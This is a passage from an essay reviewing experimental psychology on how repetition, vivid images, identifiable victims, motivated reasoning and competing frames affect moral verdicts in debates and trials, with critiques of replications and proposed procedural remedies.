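The effect could also vanish in a debate about a single act. Effron and Raj, Pillai and colleagues, and Brady and Effron all had participants rate a mixture of repeated and new wrongs. If repetition works through ease, and ease matters mainly by contrast, a judge who hears about only one act may show no effect because she has nothing new to compare it with. But the evidence favours fading anger as the explanation, and that doesn't require a comparison, so some effect probably remains, though its size is unknown.

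An experimenter could test whether repeated descriptions of an act reduce condemnation regardless of who gives them. Every judge would get the same reasons on both sides, and only how often each speaker describes the act would vary. If the speaker doesn't matter, condemnation should fall as the total number of descriptions rises. If the accuser's descriptions sustain the judges' anger and only the defender's reduce it, the two would offset each other.

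### Warnings, prompts and procedure

A warning that a story is false keeps repetition from increasing a judge's belief in it only if she remembers the warning when she gives her verdict. Effron and Raj describe an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which false headlines carried a warning at first but not later. Participants then rated the familiar headlines as more accurate than new ones, presumably because they had forgotten which ones had carried the warning. When Effron and Raj gave their own warning just before the verdict, repetition did not increase belief, but it still reduced condemnation.

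Accuracy prompts, which ask people to think about whether something is true, have a similar limit. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports that rating how truthful, instead of how interesting, headlines were on first reading weakened the later increase in belief from repetition. Orchinik and colleagues found insufficient evidence that asking about accuracy also changes the effect of repetition on condemnation. One would expect this if fading anger causes the effect, because the prompt draws attention to whether the act happened and not to how bad it was.

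Telling judges to rely on reason looks more promising, since it removed the effect in Effron's research. But the effect could disappear because judges condemn familiar wrongs more harshly or because they condemn new wrongs less harshly. An accuser would welcome the first change but might reasonably object to the second, because anger at a cruel act is not obviously an error.

Making verdicts public doesn't seem to reduce the effect of repetition. Brady and Effron asked half the participants in the social media experiment to imagine that friends and strangers would see their ratings. The researchers expected this to weaken the effect, but repetition lowered condemnation by 3.9 points in this group and by 2.3 points among those promised confidentiality.

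An accuser could also tell the judge how many other people condemn the act. When Brady and Effron highlighted over a million negative reactions to each repeated wrong, repetition still dulled people's feelings but no longer reduced their condemnation. The crowd's reaction seems to have offset the effect of repetition. But a crowd's anger is poor evidence that an act was wrong, and an accuser could cite it just as easily against an innocent person.

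Whoever runs a debate could instead give the judge one agreed description of the act and ask both speakers to refer back to it briefly. The limit on repetition would have to be strict, because the first few repetitions cause most of the harm. It would also put the accuser at a disadvantage, since a speaker who can only mention "the incident" cannot make the judge picture what the victim went through.

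## Experiments on vivid descriptions, images and identified victims

A speaker who describes a victim's injuries may have an advantage over one who can only mention "the incident". In September 2015, newspapers printed a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who had drowned. Arithmetic of Compassion's *One Picture Broke the Heart of the World* (2016) shows that Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" surged that month. The photograph probably made many people think about refugees for the first time in a while. It is harder to establish whether such images also change what people judge to be right.

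### Detail, pictures and single victims

Psychologists use "vividness" for at least three things. A speaker can add concrete detail, for instance by listing a man's wounds instead of saying that he was badly hurt. She can also show a picture, or talk about one particular victim instead of giving a number. Charity appeals often do all three, so when an appeal works it is hard to tell which part was responsible.

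Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect of having a particular victim. In one experiment, some participants lost their money, and those who kept theirs could give part of it to a loser known only by a number. They gave more if the experimenters had already drawn the number than if they were about to draw it. Small and Loewenstein also asked for donations to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for needy families. Some people read that a family "has been selected" and others that one "will be selected", but nobody learned which family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen.

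Identification may therefore matter even without any detail or picture. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, discussed four possible causes, including that people respond to proportions more than to totals. Ten deaths seem much worse in a village of 200 than among many millions. On this account, people respond strongly to a child trapped in a well because she makes up 100% of her own group.

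### Donations for one child or for millions

The best-known experiments are those of Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave statistics, such as that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food. The other had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In the first experiment, people gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about Rokia, a large effect (*d* of roughly 0.9).

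But the letters differed in more than vividness. The letter about Rokia promised that the money would go to her and improve her life, whereas the other letter made no such promise. A donor could reasonably think that $5 would do more for one girl than against a famine. People who read about Rokia also didn't report noticeably stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, which counts against the theory that sympathy made them give more. But their feelings correlated more strongly with how much they gave (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups).

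Studies that used more data found a much smaller effect. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. The three largest studies found almost no effect, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed these experiments with a correction for publication bias and also repeated the Rokia experiment. FORRT's database of replications lists this attempt as a failure in *Sympathy and callousness*, its entry for the original paper.

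| Research | What it measured | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues | Gifts for Rokia compared with gifts after statistics | 0.9 |
| Lee and Feeley | Average of 41 effects, uncorrected | 0.10 |
| Maier and colleagues | The same experiments, corrected for publication bias | 0.004 |
| Maier and colleagues | Their own replication | 0 (at most about 0.11) |

The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises the method behind it, which averages over several statistical models. One model assumes there is no effect, and the others start from assumptions that can also pull the estimate down, so an estimate near zero does not prove there is no effect. But the uncorrected average was already small, and neither the largest studies nor the replication depends on this method.

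Evidence for the related claim that people respond more to one victim than to several is also weak. In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute to the treatment of one sick child or a group of eight, with or without identifying information, chiefly a picture. The single child raised considerably more with a picture than without one. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, neither the picture nor the number of children made a detectable difference. *The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise reports no difference between appeals about one victim and many. However, *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims receive less help.

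Pictures seem to arouse feelings even when they don't change decisions. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several studies in which a child's picture made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one study, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer aroused more emotion than a description of a hospital's work but made people less willing to donate.

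The donation experiments measure giving rather than moral judgment, and someone who gives nothing to Rokia may still think her hunger a serious wrong. But these experiments are the main evidence for the common belief that a single identified victim moves people more than statistics about many victims, and they no longer support it.

### Picturing the person who dies

Amit and Greene studied moral verdicts more directly in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012; published in Spanish in 2015 as *Como ves, los fines no justifican los medios*). They suspected that mental images make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, because people picture the killing more readily than the rescue.

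Their first experiment tested whether each of about 50 people was better at matching shapes or verbal descriptions of shapes. The better people were at shapes relative to descriptions, the less they tended to accept sacrificing someone in dilemmas such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five (a correlation of 0.37). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

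In the second experiment, Amit and Greene tried to block participants' mental images. Participants read a dilemma, then watched a quick series of shapes and pressed a key whenever a shape matched the one two places earlier. They repeated this task between reading the question and answering it. On other dilemmas, they did the same task with the names of shapes, or simply waited. If tracking shapes uses the same mental capacity as picturing a scene, it should make the victim harder to picture. Participants were more accepting of the sacrifice while tracking shapes than while tracking words. The averages, reported as logarithms, were 0.55 and 0.47, or about 3.5 and 3.0 on the seven-point scale, assuming the usual base 10. Tracking words made no difference compared with waiting.

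In the third experiment, 370 people read either the footbridge case or the case with the lever and the side-track. Nearly all said they had pictured the events. They then rated whether they had pictured the one victim or the five more vividly, on a scale where 4 meant equally and lower numbers meant the one. The average was 2.8 for the footbridge and 3.8 for the lever. People who pictured the one victim more vividly also approved less of sacrificing him, which accounted for part of the difference in approval between the two cases.

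The causation in this last result could be reversed, since someone who is appalled by the push may picture the victim because she is appalled. The shape-tracking experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it had about 40 participants and needs replication. If the finding holds, vividness can affect a judge even when no advocate has shown her anything, because "he pushes the man off the bridge" is easier to picture than "five people survive."

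### Gruesome photographs in mock trials

Researchers have also tested how images affect verdicts, mostly by asking volunteers to act as jurors in a murder trial. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues (2018), which found that guilty verdicts are slightly more common when jurors see gruesome photographs than when they see neutral ones. The effect is larger when the comparison group sees no photographs, so some of it must come from seeing any photograph at all. *The influence of gruesome evidence on juror emotion and decision making*, a set of four mock-trial studies with students, also suggests that both neutral and gruesome photographs can affect jurors.

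Results differ a good deal between individual experiments. Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff (1997) gave 120 people the transcript of a murder trial, and those who also saw photographs of the victim, in colour or black and white, convicted about twice as often as those who did not. In another mock trial, 34.4% convicted after gruesome evidence and 13.9% without it, although the evidence against the defendant was the same. A doctoral thesis that tried to replicate the 1997 result found no such effect from either photographs or gruesome testimony. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied descriptions and photographs separately. Gruesome descriptions changed neither the jurors' emotions nor their verdicts, while gruesome photographs made them angrier at the defendant.

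CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* describes perhaps the most useful test, run by the psychologist Jessica Salerno. All 193 participants read about the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs. Adding gruesome photographs in colour raised convictions, and jurors' disgust seemed to explain the increase. The same photographs in black and white had no such effect. Black-and-white photographs may have seemed to have an effect in the 1997 experiment because its comparison group saw no pictures, whereas Salerno's saw neutral ones.

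Van Doorn and colleagues found nine experiments that tested whether photographs change verdicts through emotion. Disgust seemed to explain part of the effect. Fear and general bad mood did not, and most experiments on sadness and anger found no evidence that they did either. Most of the nine had fewer than 50 people per group, so they could easily have missed a modest role for anger.

Disgust doesn't always make judges harsher. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin pooled experiments that made people feel disgust for reasons unconnected with the act they were judging, such as a bad smell. The average effect on moral verdicts was a *d* of 0.11, and about zero after correction for publication bias. Van Doorn and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that disgust strengthens moral judgment, but those figures don't support that claim. A photograph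 of a wound is different because the disgust is about the case. If that difference matters, an advocate can't gain much from unrelated disgust, but might gain by showing the judge something disgusting that the accused did.

Statements from victims' families about how a crime has affected them have had less consistent effects than photographs. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* summarises a review of experiments on these statements. Of 24 experiments on the death penalty, seven found that the statements led to more death sentences and 17 found no effect. Of seven experiments on other sentences, five found that the statements led to harsher ones. Counting results like this is crude, because a small experiment can miss a real effect.

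All these studies may understate the effect for contested moral questions, which usually have serious reasons on both sides. Van Doorn and colleagues discuss a theory that emotion affects blame little when the evidence is overwhelming and more when it is ambiguous.

### When a picture is a reason

Vividness that adds no relevant fact should make no difference to a verdict. Whether a photograph adds a relevant fact depends on the question, and few real photographs clearly add none. A picture of stab wounds shows little about *who* held the knife, so it shouldn't make a juror more certain that it was the defendant, but it may show a lot about how cruel the killing was. Salerno, quoted in ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017), says that the hard question is "when is emotion informative and when is it biasing".

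There is a good argument that the number is the misleading description. Someone who reads that three million people face hunger knows the fact but may have almost no idea what hunger is like, and a photograph of one starving child can supply some of that understanding. On this view, a judge who reacts weakly to the number is making a mistake that the picture corrects. Small and colleagues don't take sides, because they say there is no correct amount to give. Nobody can therefore show that donors give too much to Rokia or too little to the millions, only that they are inconsistent.

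I would add, if a photograph could speak for itself, that it would still leave things out.

A picture of one child in a famine doesn't show how many others are affected or whether she is typical, and the advocate who chose it probably looked at dozens before picking the most moving one. An accurate picture of her can therefore mislead viewers about the famine.

An experimenter could vary the severity of the harm to find out how much of a photograph's effect comes from information. If judges who see photographs distinguish mild injuries from severe ones better than judges who read descriptions, the photographs provide useful information. They work more like a slanted phrase if they raise condemnation by the same amount however bad the injury is.

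### Who has a victim to show

When a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas, the public sent more than $700,000. Small and colleagues contrast this with the difficulty of winning support for road safety measures, which would save people whom nobody can name in advance. Whether or not the money would save more lives on the roads, only the side arguing for the rescue can show a victim's face.

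Showing people one victim can also harm other victims. In an experiment by Batson and colleagues (1995), people who watched an interview with a terminally ill child were more likely to move that child up a treatment waiting list, ahead of another child.

An advocate for unnamed people can use one identified victim to represent them. A road safety campaigner can show a child who died last year, and charities use a poster child to raise money for a general cause. This works less well for people who don't exist yet, because an advocate for future generations has to invent the victim and the judge will know the victim isn't real. In the footbridge case, the advocate for pushing could describe the five in as much detail as the one, but Amit and Greene's results suggest that judges will still tend to picture the man who falls.

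In criminal trials, the prosecution is usually the side with photographs of the body to show. Some of the prosecutors in *3D printed skulls in court* acknowledged that unpleasant photographs could strengthen their case by arousing emotion, though other lawyers called them a necessary evil for documenting injuries. Several American states have also passed laws that let prosecutors show jurors a photograph of the victim when alive, although such a photograph rarely bears on who the killer was.

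In *White mock jurors' moral emotional responses to viewing female victim photographs* (2023), photographs of a murdered woman, taken before and after her death, made White participants more likely to convict when she was White, but not when she was Latina or Black. A sympathetic photograph may therefore not help an advocate if the judge doesn't feel for the person in it.

Vividness can even backfire. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* reports that people disparage innocent victims more when the victims' suffering has a stronger emotional impact, perhaps because it is uncomfortable to believe that people suffer without deserving it.

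If verdicts behave like donations, then at Lee and Feeley's *d* of 0.10, judges who would otherwise split evenly would go against an advocate with no victim to show by about 54% to 46%. The larger effects found in mock trials would put that advocate at a far greater disadvantage.

### Answering a vivid appeal

A debater who has no identified victim to describe can still reply with statistics, or explain to the judge what the other side is doing. Small and colleagues tested both approaches. In one experiment with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading Rokia's story alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. Adding the statistics removed most of the story's advantage.

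Before the letter, half of the participants in the first experiment read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. The average gift for Rokia was $2.83 without the lesson and $1.36 with it, while the average gift after the statistics hardly changed ($1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it). The lesson's wording might have implied that people react too strongly to specific victims, so in a second experiment some people instead read that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, but with 99 people in four groups, the experiment could only have detected a large one.

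Either reply made people consistent by making them care less about Rokia. That helps an advocate who only wants to stop money going to her, but does little for one who wants people to care more about the millions, because it weakens his opponent's appeal without strengthening his own.

Small and colleagues explain this by saying that careful thought can dampen a feeling but can't easily create one. Their evidence includes a fourth experiment in which people gave less to Rokia after doing sums ($1.19) than after answering questions about their feelings ($2.34), though priming experiments like this one have a poor record of replication. They also mention an opposite result from Skitka and colleagues (2002), who asked people whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised treatment. Distracted liberals favoured patients they didn't blame for their illness, but undistracted liberals raised their support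 for the patients they blamed to the same level.

The failed replication undermines these results too. If Rokia's story raises no more money than the statistics, a reply has no advantage to remove, and the fall from $2.83 to $1.36 may partly reflect an unusually generous first group. A better test would use an image that reliably changes verdicts, such as Salerno's colour photographs, and then have a second speaker explain the effect, present a victim of her own, or do neither.

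Courts could more simply show injuries in a different medium. Black-and-white photographs show where the wounds are, and some lawyers in *3D printed skulls in court* thought a printed model could replace a gruesome photograph if it showed the injury well enough. Photographs are still needed to show soft-tissue damage, and some participants also found the printed skull upsetting.

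## Experiments on judges who want a particular answer

Motivated reasoning can affect a judge without any speaker because she already wants a particular answer, whereas a photograph affects her only if someone shows it to her. An advocate who knows which answer she wants can exploit this simply by supplying a principle that makes it look respectable. His opponent can then lose even with an equal number of speeches.

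Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2009), in *Motivated Moral Reasoning*, distinguish two ways that wanting a particular verdict can affect a judge's reasoning. It can change how responsible she holds someone for an act, or which moral principle she applies. For example, supporters of a politician who lied might decide that his staff misled him, or that lying is acceptable when it protects the country.

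### Principles that depend on the victim

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose their principles to suit their political sympathies. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. 87% said race should not matter, and 87% said the same of nationality. So most people would call it a mistake for a verdict to change with the victim's race.

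In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who pushes a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half of them, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the others, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated the act and said how far they agreed with general claims, for example that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, and agreed more with the general claims when Chip was the victim. The more conservative students showed no detectable difference.

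The same pattern appeared among 176 people who read about throwing a dying man off an overcrowded lifeboat, in versions that differed only in the man's name. The researchers asked some of them whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92% said no. The names may suggest more than race, since Chip Ellsworth III sounds rich. If liberals were reacting to his apparent wealth, they would still have been responding to something irrelevant, but the bias would be about wealth rather than race.

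Uhlmann and colleagues also tested a case meant to tempt conservatives, asking 144 students about a military attack in Iraq that foreseeably killed civilians. Conservatives found the attack more acceptable when American troops killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American ones, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Liberals showed no reliable difference. This is weaker evidence of bias than the lifeboat case, because the two versions also differ in who attacks and why. Someone who thinks only the Americans were fighting for a just cause has a reason to judge the attacks differently.

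In another experiment, the researchers tried to make 92 students want a particular answer by having them unscramble sentences containing either patriotic or multicultural words. The patriotic words made students more accepting of Iraqi deaths than the multicultural words did (4.17 against 3.59), but this is another priming experiment that needs replication.

The most useful experiment for predicting what an opponent could do had only 38 participants, all of whom judged both trolley cases. Their answers to the two were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), and all of them said race should not count. But liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both. So if an opponent asks "would you have said the same about Chip?", the judge may be consistent across the two cases and still reach a verdict that depends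 on which victim she read about first.

There is only weak evidence that it mattered which victim came first. The analysis appears to count each student's two nearly identical answers as separate observations, which would make the evidence from 38 people look stronger than it is. The students were clearly consistent, though, since 24 of the 38 gave exactly the same answers both times.

### Different facts in the same film

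A judge's sympathies can also affect what she thinks happened. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) showed people a video of a demonstration and had them act as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police for breaking it up. The police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building. The jurors had to say whether the protesters had broken a law against obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who were entering or leaving (according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog).

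All the participants watched the same film of a protest. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic, opposing abortion. The other half believed they were outside a campus recruitment office, opposing "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that barred openly gay people from the American military.

The researchers classified people by whether they favour hierarchy or equality, and by whether they favour individual choice or community. They expected people who value equality and individual choice to see more obstruction at the abortion protest, and people who value hierarchy and community to see more at the military one. People with opposing outlooks who believed they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did people who shared an outlook but had been told different things about the protesters' cause.

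An opponent would find it harder to argue with a judge who sees the facts she wants to see than with one who picks a convenient principle. He can argue against a principle once the judge has stated it. But a judge who saw the protesters block a door believes she is just reporting what was on the film, and playing it again may only confirm her impression.

### Reasons for the other side

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested how far reasons can change a moral decision someone has already made. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their chosen option, the other option, or both, and then chose again. They rarely changed their decision, even when they had read only reasons against it, and they judged the reasons for their original choice to be better.

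Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same dilemmas twice, a week apart, and reasons also seemed to explain few of the switches in their answers. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking, enjoyment of thinking or a test of careful reasoning were no more or less likely to change their answers.

Sticking to a decision does not prove bias, though. The reasons in a moral dilemma are usually obvious, so participants may have considered the other side before they chose. *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, similarly argues that someone can give contrary political evidence its full weight, become less confident and still hold the same position. A choice between two options would not detect a drop in a judge's confidence from 90% to 60%.

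Stanley and colleagues also asked participants for a decision before giving them any reasons, whereas in a trial the reasons come first. A judge who hears both sides before deciding might be easier to persuade. If so, debate organizers should avoid asking for a provisional verdict halfway through.

### Mixed evidence

An experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) suggests that hearing the other side can make disagreement worse. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. For each study, they read a card with the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it.

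Both camps thought the study on their own side was better conducted. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the conduct of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment in 2014 with 118 people online. The ratings were biased in almost the same way as before. Both camps again reported becoming more extreme, supporters by 2.6 points and opponents by 3.1. These shifts were larger than in 1979, perhaps because participants answered with online sliders instead of on paper. But people may judge poorly how much their own views have changed. None of the earlier replications that compared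 people's opinions before and after reading the studies found the camps moving apart.

In the original data, both camps said after seeing only the result cards that each study had moved them in the direction of its result. They diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, perhaps because the criticisms gave each camp grounds for dismissing the study whose result it disliked. Much of what an opponent says in a debate is criticism of this kind, so debates might divide judges in the same way. In the Guess and Coppock replication, however, the camps diverged as soon as they saw the results, so the original pattern may have been due to chance.

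Everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group with different evidence. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people with clear views on the death penalty to read different pairs of reports. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, increased crime, or did neither. There were 686 participants, according to the *Errata* to the paper. Reading two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

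Support for the death penalty moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the change among opponents could be due to chance. Someone who thinks executions are wrong in themselves can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them, so the smaller movement is reasonable, though opponents may also have been resisting the evidence. Advocates in a moral dispute should expect something similar when they win an argument about the facts.

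Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage, with 1,169 people, was closer to a debate because participants watched persuasive videos. People who already favoured a higher wage and saw two videos against it wanted a minimum about $1.70 lower than similar people who saw one video on each side. Across this experiment and the ones on the death penalty and gun control, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. Wood and Porter (2018) tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that made people believe the falsehood more strongly.

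Tone may affect how people respond to arguments against their own deeply held views. *The Fairest Test*, a post in the newsletter New Instruments, describes research in which mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme.

On the whole, the research favours letting the opponent speak. A judge may rate the opponent's evidence as weak and still move a little towards that side. The 1979 result holds as a finding about how people rate unwelcome evidence, but its reputation as a finding about how that evidence changes their views seems undeserved.

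### Frames in a real campaign

Outside the laboratory, judges have often heard the arguments for weeks and know which party makes them. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated referendum campaign on immigration in Switzerland, in which voters saw different frames for the issue and cues about where the parties stood. Voters responded by siding more strongly with the party they already supported, whichever way the frame or cue pointed. The effect was strongest among voters who knew little about politics and supported the party that the public most associated with the issue.

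If committed voters respond this way, two opposed frames would each push a partisan further towards her own side, so a second speaker would add to the effect of the first instead of cancelling it. This looks like the backlash that Guess and Coppock failed to find, so the two results need reconciling.

Party labels may explain the difference. Guess and Coppock distinguish their findings from research on party cues, which can move supporters of rival parties in opposite directions. A reader can weigh the evidence in a table of murder rates, but a party's name shows her which conclusion her own side wants. A frame used throughout a campaign may also show her this, even without the party's name. But this is a guess about one referendum, and the voters Bechtel and colleagues studied may already have made up their minds.

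### Wishes and prior beliefs

All of these experiments infer what judges want to be true from the pattern of their answers. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual designs often can't support that inference. In one design, researchers describe the same methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Either change affects both what the reader would like to be true and how plausible the claim looks, given what she already believes.

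An invented example shows how prior beliefs alone can produce the pattern. Suppose that half of all studies on deterrence are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half are so flawed that they are right only half the time. A new study finds that executions deter murder. Two readers have no preference about the answer, but one thought beforehand that there was an 80% chance that executions deter murder, and the other thought 20%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the first reader should now think there is a 60% chance that the study is sound, and the second should think 34%.

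The study should still move both of them in the same direction, the believer from 80% to 90% and the sceptic from 20% to 37%. An equally good study with the opposite result would put them back where they started. Guess and Coppock observed a similar pattern, in which the camps disagreed about a study's quality but moved the same way after reading it.

The protest experiment is open to the same objection. A juror who believes that abortion protesters often block clinic doors might see it happen in ambiguous footage even if she didn't want to see it. Her verdict would still be unfair to these protesters. Kahan's group suggests separating wishes from prior beliefs by testing people on issues too new for them to have real beliefs about.

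Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, ran four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result, and their ratings served as a benchmark for the ratings of people who knew the result. Partisans who knew the result gave biased ratings, and their preferences and prior beliefs each contributed separately to the bias.

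This is the best evidence here that wishes affect judgment independently of prior beliefs, but it depends on how well a questionnaire measures those beliefs. If it measures them imprecisely, some of their influence will look like the influence of wishes. The participants were also judging scientific methods, not weighing one moral reason against another, and there is no blind benchmark for how much a moral reason ought to count.

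### Whether both camps are equally biased

A court or debate organiser who can't find impartial judges could appoint equal numbers from each side, but that works only if the two sides are about equally biased. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 studies of whether people judge information more favourably when it suits their politics. The average correlation was 0.245 (a *d* of about 0.5), and it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

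Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, reject the conclusion. They point out that researchers chose the issues and materials in those studies for other purposes, and argue that these choices were systematically biased against revealing a difference between the camps. They also argue, as Tappin and colleagues do, that the studies measured rational updating from different beliefs.

Ditto and colleagues reply in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the studies covered a wide variety of issues central to political conflict and compared the camps fairly. They add that they had no prior preference for either answer and that their own laboratory had published findings on both sides.

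Baron and Jost have a point that average bias across many issues depends on which issues researchers happened to study. Uhlmann and colleagues found bias only in liberals when they varied the victim's race and only in conservatives when they used the Iraq war. Equal average bias between liberals and conservatives would therefore not guarantee a balanced panel on any given question. An organiser would need to know how strongly each camp cares about that question.

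### Remedies

Asking people to be fair doesn't seem to work. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, used the death penalty materials again with different instructions. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Other participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this removed the bias from their ratings. Most people probably think they are already being objective, so they need to be told what to do differently. The second instruction may also stop people from making legitimate use of their prior beliefs, as the two readers in the invented example do.

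When a debater relies on a convenient principle, his opponent can ask the judge whether she would accept it if it helped the other side. But the opponent wants to win, so he will ask only when the answer is likely to help him. Uhlmann and colleagues' results with students suggest that the question is also less useful after the judge has given a verdict, because she can be consistent simply by applying her first answer to the second case. Whoever runs the debate can ask it neutrally and before the verdict.

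Only whoever sets the procedure can hide the facts that reveal which side benefits. Once the first speaker has said that the protesters oppose abortion, his opponent can't make the judge forget it. A court could instead show jurors the film, ask whether anyone blocked the door, and reveal the protesters' cause afterwards. In the lifeboat case, it could leave out the man's name. Kahan and colleagues also discuss jury selection and group deliberation as possible remedies, which a court would also have to arrange.

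Hiding facts from judges does not work when those facts are the subject of the dispute. Nobody can judge an argument about abortion without knowing that it is about abortion. Hidden facts may also be relevant to the judgment, as the cause each side was fighting for in Iraq arguably is.

In those cases, a procedure could at least use people's wish to be consistent. The students who judged both trolley cases stuck almost perfectly to their first answer, and the victim's name had biased that answer. If a judge first had to decide whether sacrificing one person to save 100 is acceptable when all are strangers, she might hold to that answer when she learned who they were. None of these experiments tested this, and advocates would argue over how to word the anonymous version.

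## Experiments that set one frame against another

The Swiss voters whom Bechtel and colleagues studied had been hearing both sides for weeks, so their answers can't show how a reply affects a judge who has just heard one frame. Other political scientists have tested this more directly by controlling which frames each person sees. In the basic design, some participants read a frame for a policy, some read a frame against it, some read both and some read neither. The framing effect without a reply is the difference between the answers of people who read only the favourable frame and those of people who read only the opposing one. If the frames cancel out, people who read both should answer like people who read neither.

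A matching average isn't enough to show this, though. Suppose judges are asked whether an extremist group may hold a rally, and half of them care more about liberty while half care more about public order. The invented figures below show the share of each half who would allow the rally.

| Frames heard | Liberty comes first | Order comes first | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 50% |
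| Free speech only | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Public safety only | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Both, and judges follow their values | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both, and judges are merely confused | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows have the same average, but the confused judges' answers no longer depend on anything they care about. A researcher therefore has to measure people's values as well as their verdicts.

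### Back to the judge's own values

The rally example comes from *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997). Students watched a television news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. Those who saw the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan's right to speak. The frames seem to have worked by changing how much weight students gave to public order, which they would have known was at stake anyway.

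In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) objected to experiments that give each person only one frame. They argued that in real politics the other side nearly always answers, so these experiments show how people behave in a situation they seldom meet. They ran two survey experiments in which some respondents heard both frames. One was about a rally by an extremist group. The other was about government spending on the poor, which one frame presented as a chance for poor people to get ahead and the other as a cause of higher taxes.

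People who heard a single frame tended to go along with it, while those who heard both gave answers that fitted their own values more closely. For example, people who heard both frames and cared more about order than freedom tended to oppose the rally, even though they had just heard the case for free speech. This result (fourth row of the table) is the most encouraging evidence in this literature that an opponent can undo a slanted presentation.

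An opponent who restores a judge to her prior values removes the frame's influence but leaves everything else in place, including any prejudice she already had, so how good this result is depends on how good her values are. It is the right result if the purpose of hearing two speakers is to find out what the public already thinks. But if the purpose is to help the judge reach a better verdict than she would have reached alone, the debate has only prevented the harm that a single speaker would have done.

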